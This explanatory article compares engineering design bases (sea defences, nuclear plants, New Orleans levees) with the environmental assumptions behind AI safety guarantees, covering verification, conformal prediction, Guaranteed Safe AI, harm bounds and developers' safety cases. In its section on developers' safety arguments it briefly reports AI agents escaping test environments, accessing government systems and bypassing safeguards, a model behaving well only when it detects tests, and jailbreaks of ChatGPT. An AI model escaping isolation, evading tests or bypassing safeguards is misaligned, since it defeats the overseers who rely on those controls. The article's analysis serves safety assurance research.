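# Beyond-design-basis events and AI safety guarantees that assume a bounded environment

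## What a design basis is and what a conditional guarantee promises

A design basis specifies the conditions and events that a system must withstand, and their sizes. Engineers write one for a nuclear plant, a power grid or a flood defence before they decide how thick a wall should be or how much power a pump needs. It sets bounds on disturbances and conditions, such as water level or wind speed, and the designers claim that the system will do its job within those bounds. An exceedance occurs when a disturbance or condition passes its bound. A beyond-design-basis event is one that is larger than, or different from, anything in the design basis.

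Many AI safety claims rest on a proof that a system will behave safely as long as its surroundings stay within assumed limits. Even if the proof is correct, the surroundings may go beyond those limits, just as storms and earthquakes have exceeded the limits that engineers designed for.

### A sea defence and its limits

A modest example is the rock armour revetment, a sloping bank of heavy stones that breaks the force of the waves, that planners were considering in October 2021 for Porth Mellon Beach in the Isles of Scilly, off the south-west tip of England. The design statement (Council of the Isles of Scilly, 2021) lists the sea conditions the revetment has to withstand: a still water level of 4.24 metres above the survey datum, a significant wave height (the average height of the highest third of the waves) of 1.01 metres and a wave period of 12.51 seconds. The highest astronomical tide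 at the beach is 3.39 metres, which leaves about 0.85 metres for storm surge and rising seas. The designers obtained these figures from a numerical model, using a combination of water level and waves with a return period of 200 years and allowing for climate change over a 50-year life.

The designers also listed the assumptions that the existing ground could carry the rocks without much settlement, as trial pits suggested, and that the earth bank between the beach and the road would stay up while the revetment was built against it.

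Designers of coastal defences accept that a sea worse than the one they design for is possible. Dominic Reeve, Vanesa Magar and Shunqi Pan, coastal engineers at the University of Plymouth, explain in Ingenia's *Offshore Defences* that designers start by asking what level of event people want to defend against, because nobody can guarantee to prevent all flooding, and the cost would probably be prohibitive even if somebody could. In the UK, designers typically choose a one-in-200-year event for new coastal defences. In the Netherlands, much of which lies below sea level, the guidance is one in 10,000 years.

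Anyone who sets a bound this way should expect the sea to exceed it sometimes. If the chance of an exceedance is 1/T every year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one exceedance in n years is 1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ. For T = 200 and the revetment's 50-year life, that is about 22 percent. Over 200 years, the period in Ingenia's example, it is 63 percent.

Cost is one reason for a limit. Another is that the environments and events a system might meet form an infinite set, which engineers must reduce to a list they can work through, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. Engineers do this by choosing justified worst cases that bound the rest, such as the largest credible tsunami or the biggest projectile that could strike a reactor building. This works best where damage grows with the size of the disturbance. For example, a wall that stops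 a high wave will normally stop a lower one. Inputs to a machine-learned system often have no such ordering, so the worst case is harder to identify. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be difficult to list events with adequate coverage for AI applications.

Nuclear regulation defines the idea most formally. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a design basis as the range of conditions and events that designers explicitly take into account, so that a facility can withstand them without exceeding authorized limits. The industry handbook *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (NEI, 2000) reproduces the US legal definition, which describes the chosen values as "reference bounds for design".

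Official definitions of "beyond design basis" differ slightly. The IAEA's 2021 guide *Design of Nuclear Installations Against External Events Excluding Earthquakes* defines a beyond-design-basis external event as a hazard level above those considered for design. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) glossary entry *Beyond design-basis accidents* covers accident sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. The IAEA definition is based on the size of the hazard and the NRC's on a judgement about likelihood, and a system can face events of either kind.

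### From a proof about a model to a fact about the world

A guarantee is a claim about a system's behaviour that someone has reached by proof or analysis, and that holds if its assumptions hold. An assumption is a condition on the world, the system or the data that the guarantee needs in order to apply. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give these terms an exact form. Their subject is cyber-physical systems, meaning physical machines under computer control, such as automated vehicles. They distinguish four things:

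- w, the real system;
- e, the environmental conditions that the system meets in operation, such as weather, lighting or human behaviour;
- m, the mathematical model that stands in for the system during design;
- x, the material that engineers use at the design stage, such as training data and calibration logs.

An abstract guarantee, which Li and colleagues write as Ĝ, is a property of m and x. An analyst can establish it at a desk, by proving a theorem or by computing every state that the model can reach. An operational guarantee, G, is a property of w and e, the real system in its real surroundings. The assumption A ranges over all four, because it concerns the match between what is on paper and what is outside. With ⊨ read as "satisfies", the transfer rule is:

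(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (w, e, m, x ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

In words: if the model has the property, and the assumptions are true of the world, then the real system has the property too.

The Scilly designers did not use these terms, but the terms fit their work easily. The stones on the beach are w, and the sea on a given night is e. The numerical model and the design calculations are m, and the trial-pit results belong to x. Ĝ is the calculated result that the revetment stays in place in the design sea. A contains the bound on water and waves and everything the designers assumed about the ground. G is what the people living behind the beach care about.

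AI safety researchers call the part of m that describes the surroundings a world model. It is the mathematical description of the environment against which engineers verify a system. For an autopilot, Bloomfield and Rushby would include the aircraft, the aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors with their failure modes, and the people who interact with the system.

Li and colleagues require an assumption to be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could show it to be untrue. Their survey excludes statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably", because nobody could say what would count as a violation. One usable assumption, which they quote from the control engineers Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay, is that at most k of any m consecutive sensor measurements are missing. Yang and Ozay proved their controller safe only under that condition, and anyone with a log of the measurements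 can check whether it held by counting the missing ones.

If an assumption is false, we can conclude nothing about the real system from the transfer rule. The revetment might survive a sea of 4.6 metres because the designers left some margin, which is the distance between a bound and the point at which the system fails. The sea might also pull it apart, and the proof gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

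Li and colleagues call assumptions necessary conditions. The assumptions are necessary for the proof to apply to the world, but a system can be safe without them, for reasons that no proof covers. An operator who treats every exceedance as a disaster has therefore misunderstood the guarantee, as has one whose system survives an exceedance and who concludes that the guarantee will cover the next.

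The same holds for guarantees that promise a probability. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases to attach an error rate to new predictions. An engineer might use it to prove that a vehicle's warning system will miss at most 5 percent of dangerous situations. The proof assumes that the cases on the road come from the same distribution as the past ones. If the engineer collected the past cases in daylight and the vehicle now drives at night, the proof no longer supports the 5 percent figure, and the miss rate could be 3 percent or 40 percent. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state both how often the property should hold across runs of the system and how confident they are in that rate given the data they happened to collect. Those numbers make the promise clearer, but both still depend on assumed distributions, so the promise remains conditional.

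### Three ways to leave a design basis

The simplest way for an event to exceed a design basis is for a listed disturbance to be larger than the designers assumed. The best-known case is the tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, and Hurricane Katrina in 2005 is another. According to PI Process Instrumentation's *IPET Report on Flood Control During Katrina*, which summarises the official engineering inquiry, a record surge with long-period waves exceeded the design conditions in parts of New Orleans and devastated the levees there. The designers had worked to a "Standard Project Hurricane" from 1965 and had given little thought to how the system would perform in a worse storm. Overtopping was inevitable during Katrina, but the inquiry found that missing sections, low crests and erodible soil increased the damage.

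Several listed disturbances can also occur at the same time. Suppose designers check a wall against the design water level on a calm day, and then against the design waves at an ordinary tide. A storm that brings both is outside what they checked, even though the water level and the waves are each within their own limit. A surge can also make the waves larger. Ingenia gives a rule of thumb that a wave can be no taller than 0.78 of the water depth, so where depth limits the waves, an extra metre of surge lets waves up to 0.78 metres taller reach the wall. In the North Sea flood of 1953, an unusually large surge arrived with high tides, and more than 300 people died in England and about six times as many on the European mainland. The blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 also resulted from several interacting problems.

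Designers can include combinations of hazards in the design basis, as those on Scilly did when they specified water and waves jointly. The IAEA asks for this in nuclear design and names pairs that tend to occur together, such as high winds with flooding and earthquakes with tsunamis. It also asks designers to assume that a plant loses its outside power supply during an extreme external event, unless they can rule out a causal link between the two. This advice addresses common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several protections that the designers had counted as independent. For example, a flood that reaches all of a plant's pumps can disable the spares that protect it well against random breakdowns.

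The remaining way to leave the design basis is through a kind of disturbance that nobody listed. The IAEA's guide names dozens of hazards, from aircraft crashes and sandstorms to drifting ice, but cautions that the list might not be exhaustive for every site. Bloomfield and Rushby separate known threats that people dismissed as incredible or ignored from threats that were truly unknown. Someone auditing a guarantee can usually reopen the record of a dismissed threat, but an unknown threat leaves no record. Unlisted disturbances are also hard to notice while they are happening. Suppose a controller's proof assumes that the number of missing measurements is limited and that every measurement that arrives is accurate. If a faulty sensor delivers wrong readings on time, the count of missing measurements stays at zero and the bound appears to hold.

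### Failure inside the bound

A system can also fail while every disturbance is within its limit. Then the guarantee was false, and it is a mistake to blame an extreme event. Some of the defenses in New Orleans failed this way in the same storm. PI Process Instrumentation reports that foundations gave way before the water reached the design level at the 17th Street Canal, at two places on the London Avenue Canal and at one in the Inner Harbor Navigation Canal. Ingenia's *Investigating New Orleans* also puts the surge on the 17th Street and London Avenue canals below the design height.

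The Los Angeles Times' *Army Corps Admits Design Flaws in New Orleans Levees* (June 2006) describes how the levees failed. Rising water tilted the flood walls away from the canals and opened a narrow gap along the base. Water ran into the gap, cut the levee in two and soaked into the foundation until the embankment shifted. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which was responsible for the levees, admitted that it had not recognised this possibility and had misjudged the soil's strength. Outside investigators, including a team from the University of California, Berkeley, said the Corps had ignored its own research predicting such failures.

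The transfer rule formally survives this case if A includes "the soil is as strong as we estimated" and "the walls fail only in the ways we modelled", because A was then false and the proof never applied. But the protection promised to residents had only one visible condition, the height of the water, and the water stayed within that limit. The case is a good argument for writing conditions about the ground into the open list, as the Scilly designers did. It also shows why investigators need to compare the actual load with the bound before they recommend anything, since higher walls would have helped where the surge came over the top but not where a foundation failed at a lower water level.

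### The question for AI

Engineers usually present a guarantee as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use and environment. The aerospace, rail and nuclear power industries have long relied on safety cases. AI developers have begun to write them too, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that AI disrupts nearly all the premises behind traditional safety cases. One difficulty is that an AI model's behaviour depends closely on the context in which people place it, and another is that the system itself may change. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that a case record how the system can change during the period the safety claim covers, and notes that controls, permissions and oversight arrangements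 may belong in the justification.

The AI proposal closest to the engineering tradition is "Guaranteed Safe AI", which combines a formal safety specification, a world model and a verifier that checks the system against both. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby, who have spent decades on the assurance of critical systems, treated it as an exception among AI safety frameworks, which otherwise relied on weak evidence. But they found that it covered only three of the eight steps in traditional safety engineering. The missing steps included hazard analysis, which identifies the circumstances that could lead to harm, and requirements validation, which checks that the safety requirements cover all of those circumstances.

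According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has been caused by a failure to verify that the software met its requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements, and often to the assumptions about the environment behind them. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor. If AI follows the same pattern, better proofs will reduce risk less than their rigour suggests, and more of the risk will depend on the conditions attached to them. Deciding how to set a guarantee's bounds, and how operators should monitor them and respond to violations, requires a list of what the guarantee assumes.

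## Listing what an AI safety guarantee assumes about its environment

Anyone who relies on a guarantee needs to know exactly what it promises, which bound the promise depends on, what still holds if that bound is exceeded, and whether anybody would notice. Researchers rarely state their assumptions precisely enough to answer these questions, according to the survey of cyber-physical systems in which Li and colleagues set out their transfer rule.

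### What published guarantees state and leave out

Li and colleagues read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 dealt with verification, 36 with control and 25 with runtime assurance (checking and correcting a system while it operates). They used grounded theory, in which researchers build categories from the material rather than choosing them in advance. On a first reading, they marked every guarantee, every condition it needed and any stated consequence of the condition failing. They looked for phrases such as "given", "subject to" and "provided that", since authors do not always write "assume". They then sorted the assumptions under 14 tags, merging and splitting the tags until the definitions stopped changing, and double-coded a sample of 10 to 20 percent to check for consistency.

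The resulting list had 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. An assumption could have several tags, so the assumptions had 637 tag entries in total, and the percentages below are shares of those entries.

Modelling accounted for 53.8 percent of the entries. The most common tag, at 35.5 percent, covered the mathematical form of the model, and the next, at 14.3 percent, covered how faithfully the model matches the real system. The environment and the other agents in it accounted for 7.1 percent, and sensing and perception for 8.5 percent. Conditions beyond the assumed bounds usually reach a system from its surroundings and through its sensors, yet these two groups made up less than a sixth of the entries.

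Researchers' statements about sensing and perception were often vague. A missed obstacle or an outdated detection can make a vehicle unsafe, yet Li and colleagues found perception assumptions less often in safety guarantees than in guarantees of feasibility or performance. They infer that many researchers take accurate sensing for granted.

Assumptions specific to neural networks were rare, although networks are common in these systems. The few that appeared mostly described training, such as a limit on how sharply a network's output can change when its input changes. Most authors treated the network as just another function in the model, so when such a guarantee fails, it is hard to tell whether the network was responsible. Many safety and robustness guarantees also held only from a declared set of starting states, and a reader can easily mistake one of these for a guarantee about every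 starting state.

Li and colleagues excluded research on security, real-time scheduling and human-machine interaction from their survey, so the scarcity of assumptions about attackers and human behaviour partly reflects what they chose to include. They also could not count unstated assumptions directly, so they inferred them from what each type of guarantee ought to need.

A familiar guarantee in this literature is that a controller will keep a machine safe under any disturbance up to a stated size. AI safety guarantees have the same form, but the disturbance can be a change to an image, a drift in the data or a fact about the world that is missing from the model.

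### Small changes to a known input

Suppose a neural network f labels images. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that small changes to an image x cannot change its label:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, f gives x′ the same label as x

The condition on the left means that no single pixel value changes by more than ε. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds (2026)* defines this property, local robustness, slightly more generally, allowing other measures of distance. If the proof is correct, no accident or attacker can change the label while keeping every pixel change within the bound ε.

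Researchers work with small bounds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a test on vision transformers, a type of image network, in which each pixel value may change by at most ε = 1/255. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so this is a single step, too small to see. The proposers had cut the two networks to fewer than 80,000 parameters each to make verification possible, and the networks labelled only about 60 percent of unaltered images correctly. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, far fewer than a current language model. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) adds that proving the harder properties with a reasonable amount of computing is often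 still infeasible.

A more basic difficulty is that a proof about a photograph of a stop sign covers only pictures within ε of that photograph. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that designers would like to know about all the relevant images, while most verifiers handle them one at a time. A car's camera records new scenes, which are usually far from every verified photograph and almost never within ε of one. The camera's input can therefore fall outside the bound even on a clear day when nothing is wrong.

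Pixel distance is also a poor unit for weather or lighting, since a little fog changes most of the pixels by more than 1/255. Some researchers use more meaningful units. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) describes a disturbance to a steering network's camera image by a single number, its strength. At points all along a lap, the verifier calculates an interval that contains every steering value the network could produce over the whole range of strengths. The paper presents this as one part of a safety case, not a substitute for one.

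In another of the competition's tests, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A second network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading and two other numbers, which represent changes in the surroundings and can range from −0.8 to 0.8. The proof covers every image that the generator can produce within those ranges. This comes closer to describing the environment, but an observer on the taxiway couldn't tell whether the evening light corresponds to 0.7, which the proof covers, or 0.9, which it doesn't.

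Operators also should not read the competition's bounds as hazard estimates. For a test on power grids, the proposers adjusted the size of the disturbance by checking whether a standard attack could easily find a violation, and they acknowledge that the disturbance does not exactly match physical laws. This is a sensible way to compare software, but the resulting bound reflects how hard the problem is for the tools and may have little to do with how much the load on a real grid varies.

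The proof supports no conclusion beyond ε. During operation, an engineer can measure an input's distance from the nearest verified image, but that mostly confirms that the proof does not apply. If somebody has altered the input, the engineer does not have the original to compare it with. The list of assumptions should also include the hardware and software that run the network, because *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a proof about the mathematical network need not hold for the deployed one.

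### A promised error rate

Conformal prediction offers a weaker promise over a much wider range of inputs. In its simplest version, an engineer takes a trained model, sets aside n past cases that the model did not learn from, and records the size of the model's error on each. To promise that an interval will contain the true value with probability 1 − α, the engineer sorts the errors and picks the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 past cases and a target of 90 percent, this is the 90th smallest. The interval for the next case extends that far on either side of the model's prediction, and the guarantee is

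P(the interval contains the true value) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them was equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. Independent cases from a single distribution are exchangeable, but cases that follow a trend are not, because the newest one tends to differ from the rest.

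Exchangeability has no dial like ε, but Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out how much of the promise survives without it. When the cases are independent but their distribution changes, the loss of coverage satisfies

loss ≤ 2 × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / (n + 1)

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of past case i and that of the new case, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If all 99 past cases are at a distance of 0.05 from the new one, the loss is at most about 10 percentage points, so a 90 percent guarantee falls to about 80 percent. At a distance of 0.5, the loss could be as much as 99 points, which leaves no guarantee.

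Engineers can reduce the loss by giving more weight to the past cases they trust most. If the data drift over time, they might multiply the weight by 0.99 for every step back, so that a case from 100 steps ago counts for about 37 percent as much as a new one. The formula then applies the same weights to the distances. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that cases unlike the new one add little to the loss if their weight is low. Lowering the weights also shrinks the effective sample and often widens the interval. If no past case has any weight, the loss is zero, but the interval includes every possible value and is useless.

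Barber and colleagues tested both versions on records of electricity use in Australia. The ordinary method's coverage fell far below its 90 percent target for a substantial period, while the weighted method's stayed close to it.

Of the five families, only this one gives a figure for how much an exceedance weakens the guarantee. The figure depends on the distances between distributions, though, and nobody knows in advance how far tomorrow's distribution will be from today's. Barber and colleagues say that using the weighted method means assuming that the weighted sum of these distances is small. They add that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell beforehand whether a shift will make the intervals too narrow or too wide.

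An exceedance can at least be detected afterward if the true values become known. A grid operator can count the misses once it learns how much electricity people used, but a hospital cannot if it never follows up with the patients it sends home.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Guaranteed Safe AI proposals extend the guarantee from one prediction to everything a system does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines such a system as one whose world model, safety specification and verifier together produce a quantitative guarantee. Ideally, people set the specification by deliberating collectively about risk. The verifier may produce a proof that the specification holds for all inputs, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or a weaker result, an estimate of that bound that converges on the correct value as computing power grows.

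For the strongest version, call a possible course of events a history. The argument then has two premises:

1. Every history that the world model allows is acceptable.
2. Every history that could really happen is among those that the world model allows.

The conclusion that every history that could really happen is acceptable depends on two premises. The verifier establishes the first, that every history the model allows is acceptable. The second, that the model allows every history that could really happen, is an assumption, and it is how this family of guarantees bounds the environment. Dalrymple and colleagues include it in their definition, which requires the model to cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification.

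If something happens that the model does not allow, the proof's guarantee no longer applies. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse delivery robot that trains in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts it has never encountered use the same route. An operator might notice such an event if the robot's observations contradict its model, but here the contradiction appears only once the robot is among the forklifts.

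### The dispute over world models

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI object that no model matches the world. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replies that a model only has to be sound, meaning that whatever it rules out cannot happen. A sound model can still be imprecise. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 45. Engineers call such a model a sound over-approximation because it allows everything that can happen and some things that cannot.

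Ammann adds that a model can skip small-scale detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, where the hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber. A rough substitute with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. The substitute has no certified limit on its error, as Ammann acknowledges, so the robot is good evidence that a coarse model can be useful but not that one can be sound.

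Andrew Dickson doubts that formal models can cover the physical dangers that people worry about most. One disputed example is a DNA synthesis machine that provably never makes a dangerous virus. Critics argue that predicting virulence would require simulating an entire body at the molecular level. Ammann answers that a cruder test would be enough, one that rejects any virus coding for a protein that might help it enter a human cell. The rule would also block some helpful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts this drawback. The rule would be sound only if the test covered every route by which a virus can enter a cell, and the verifier has to assume this claim about biology.

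Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted, thinks it absurd to claim that anyone can feasibly build over-approximations that are both sound and informative. Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates limit the discussion to closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the method is feasible, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when asked why it matters. Ammann had listed systems that can model and exploit human psychology among the method's targets. Another critic, with a background in program synthesis, asked how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology.

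A model in which any action might lead to any result is sound, but a verifier that used it would reject every action. A useful model has to be sound and still rule out enough results for the verifier to approve some useful actions. Building one seems plausible for an electrical grid, since engineers know the physics and can measure most of what matters. It doesn't seem plausible for a conversation, because a sound model has to include every way the listener might react to a message, and nobody knows how to rule out enough reactions for the verifier to approve any message.

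The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Ammann recommends the method for domains with solid science and little chaos, such as grids and supply chains, but considers it unpromising for safe chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. Ammann also suggests verifying a system for a short period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes again. This makes the second premise easier to believe, because the model has to hold for a day rather than a decade. But the critics are right about open settings, at least for now, and a guarantee for a grid controller is not evidence that a general-purpose assistant is safe.

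### What Guaranteed Safe AI projects had delivered by late 2026

As Hatfield-Dodds has said, a demonstration would do more to settle the argument than further debate. The best-known attempt is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple led its first phase. ARIA set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would analyse and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with quantitative guarantees like those expected in nuclear power and passenger aviation. The original plan in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* included £18 million for a non-profit to develop the machine learning, and a search for users in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

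ARIA then moved away from its original plan for the machine-learning work, expanded the work on mathematical tools, and shifted the applications towards cybersecurity. It expected the first efforts to focus on cybersecurity and microelectronics. The revised plan, *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, describes an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents would use to produce formally verified artifacts quickly and at large scale.

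These accounts describe a toolkit under development and new targets for it, not a gatekeeper operating in a power grid or a clinical trial. The change of direction does not prove the critics right, since a funder can have many reasons to change a plan. But the second premise is easiest to defend for software and microchips, because people design them to follow exact rules. Faster proofs will also make the first premise easier to establish, but they will not prove that a world model has left nothing out.

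The same difficulty arises in research on agents that learn. Delgrange reviews methods that build verification into training and finds that they require an accurate model of whatever affects safety, require full knowledge of the environment's dynamics, or do not scale to large domains. In open-ended settings, Delgrange writes, "such assumptions collapse". Delgrange proposes continually measuring how well the model fits the environment and adjusting the guarantee accordingly, but this is a research agenda, and Delgrange presents no working system.

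### A ceiling on harm across many theories

If nobody can be sure of one world model, a natural step is to use many. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of theories of the world, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. If all the theories fit the data equally well, the cautious policy is to use the highest risk that any of them predicts for a proposed action. The true risk cannot be higher than that, because the right theory is in the set.

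Theories do not all fit the data equally well, so Bengio and colleagues weight them. Each theory starts with a prior probability. As data arrive, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the theories that predicted the data well and lowers the rest. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. For example, if three theories have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2, the guardrail keeps the second because 0.3 is more than 0.2 × (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.18, and drops the third because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.2.

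The main result is the harm bound, in which "bound" means a ceiling on a probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every time step and for every action under consideration,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm) that any remaining theory gives

provided that α < δ × (the prior probability of the true theory). The guardrail rejects an action if the right-hand side exceeds a chosen threshold. Unlike conformal prediction, this does not require the data to come from one unchanging distribution.

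The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list from the beginning, with a prior above zero. Statisticians call this assumption realizability, and it serves as the design basis here. If the true theory is missing, its prior is zero, and no positive α satisfies the condition. All the remaining theories may then predict that an action is safe when it is not.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simple game. An agent chose among ten actions with unknown rewards on each of up to 25 turns, and the game exploded if a reward passed a threshold. The agent considered 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at the start, so the theorem requires an α below about 1 in 20,000 for a failure probability δ of 5 percent. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. Explosions were frequent when α was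 close to 1 because the guardrail rarely intervened.

The researchers always drew the true rule from the 1,024 on the list, so the experiment tests the guardrail only when its central assumption holds. It also shows that limiting the risk of each action can still leave a large total risk. Even a guardrail given the true rule allowed many explosions at a threshold of 10 percent per action, because 25 actions with that risk give a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion.

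An unsigned commentary, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that the assumption is circular, because checking that the list contains an adequate theory of an open-ended world would require solving the problem the guarantee was supposed to address. The commentary adds that there is no fallback if the check fails, which is slightly too strong. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data from one distribution, the probabilities can still settle on the theories closest to the truth when the true theory is not on the list. But "closest" means best at predicting the observations. A theory can predict ordinary days very well and still be wrong about the rare action that causes a disaster, so the guaranteed limit on harm no longer holds.

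The charge of circularity is fair for open settings but too harsh for closed ones like the game, where the designers could list every possible rule. In a richer world they could make the list longer, but the same total probability would then have to cover more theories, so the prior on the true one tends to shrink. α must then be lower, which keeps more theories in play and makes the guardrail reject more actions. The same trade-off divides Ammann and the critics, since considering a broader set of possibilities makes it more likely that the truth is included but less likely that any given action is approved. Bengio and colleagues list as open problems how to limit overcaution and how to manage without one theory that correctly describes everything.

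A missing theory is hard to detect. If every theory on the list predicts the data badly, something is wrong, but good predictions do not show that the list is complete. Bengio and colleagues describe a particularly difficult case in which one theory predicts harm and another predicts only that the system will record harm. The data cannot distinguish the two while the recording works, and if someone tampers with the recording, the evidence starts to favour the wrong theory.

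### Developers' safety arguments

The companies that build the most capable models argue that a model is safe enough because certain controls are in place and certain tests came out well. They do not have a theorem of any of these kinds for the whole system. Their arguments typically assume that the model cannot reach the internet during testing, that the tests resemble actual use, and that only a limited number of people will try hard to misuse the model.

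Developers make such arguments mostly in prose, but their skeleton can be written as an inequality. If A₁ to Aₖ are the assumptions, then

P(harm) ≤ P(harm while every assumption holds) + P(A₁ fails) + … + P(Aₖ fails)

Suppose tests support a figure of 1 in 10,000 for the first term, and the isolation has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. The ceiling on the risk is then just over 1 in 100, and better test results will barely lower it. A developer who reports only the first term leaves out nearly all of the risk that the argument allows.

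The most general assumption is that a system will operate in the same conditions in which it was tested. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an automated vehicle that drives a million miles without a safety driver having to intervene. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, but only in the same operating conditions. If other drivers become more aggressive around automated vehicles as they get used to them, the figure may no longer hold. Here the system changes its own environment, a problem that the designers of a sea wall do not face. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the mere use of powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and they advise developers to assume that conditions will shift.

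Tests can also be unrepresentative because somebody is trying to defeat them. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues raise a more worrying possibility, that a model could detect the signs of a test and behave well only during tests. More tests of the same type would not reveal the problem.

Isolation is the easiest of these assumptions to state and to check, and it has already failed. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the UK House of Commons, lists AI agents that broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 that one of its research models had gained limited internet access. Network logs can reveal such a breach if the model cannot interfere with them.

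Developers often rely on several layers of protection, and the combined failure rate depends on whether the layers fail independently. If two filters each miss 1 harmful request in 1,000 and their misses are independent, then by Dalrymple and colleagues' reasoning both will miss 1 in a million. If the same trick fools both filters, they could both miss as many as 1 in 1,000. The list of assumptions should therefore include independence, along with isolation and representative tests.

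### The five families compared

| Family | What it promises | Bound or assumption about the environment | What an exceedance costs | Whether anyone can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network verification | The label stays the same for every input within ε of x | The input is within ε of a verified input, and the deployed network behaves like the verified one | The whole proof, for that input | Partly. Engineers can measure the distance to verified inputs, but cannot recover the original of an altered one |
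| Conformal prediction | The interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α | Past and new cases are exchangeable | Some coverage, up to a limit that grows with the shift in the data | Yes, after the fact, if the true values arrive |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | The system meets its specification in every history that the world model allows | The model allows everything relevant that could really happen | The whole guarantee, for events outside the model | Sometimes, if observations contradict the model before harm occurs |
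| Harm bound of Bengio and colleagues | The true risk of an action is no higher than the most cautious remaining theory predicts, with probability at least 1 − δ | The true theory is on the list, with a prior large enough for the chosen α | The ceiling on harm, although the probabilities may still settle on the closest theories | Rarely. Poor predictions are a warning, but good ones do not show that the list is complete |
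| Developers' safety arguments | Risk is acceptable while the stated controls and conditions hold | The isolation works, tests resemble use, misuse is limited and protections fail independently | Every part of the argument that uses the failed assumption | Isolation: often, from logs. Representative tests and limited misuse: only in part, and often late |

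## Choosing how large a disturbance to design for

An engineer can use a list of assumptions to identify which quantities need a bound, but somebody still has to choose the numbers. Designers usually do this in one of three ways. They take the worst event on record and add a margin, estimate the largest event that is physically possible, or choose a yearly probability of exceedance and calculate the corresponding event size. Flood protection in the United States includes examples of each.

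### The worst event on record plus a margin

Consolidated Edison, New York City's electric utility, had a key substation in lower Manhattan that could withstand a surge of 12.5 feet. The company expected no surge above 11 feet, a record that had stood for nearly two centuries, according to the Associated Press' *NYC utility prepped for big storm, got bigger one* (2012). In October 2012 the storm Sandy brought 14 feet of water and flooded the substation. This cut power to about 220,000 customers, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Increasing Manhattan’s Energy Resilience through Storm Hardening* (2024).

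Sources differ on what the previous record was. The City of New York gives the previous record water level at the Battery, on Manhattan's southern tip, as 10 feet, during Hurricane Donna in 1960. The "worst event on record" can also change a great deal depending on how far back people look, which mattered for the tsunami estimates at Fukushima Daiichi too.

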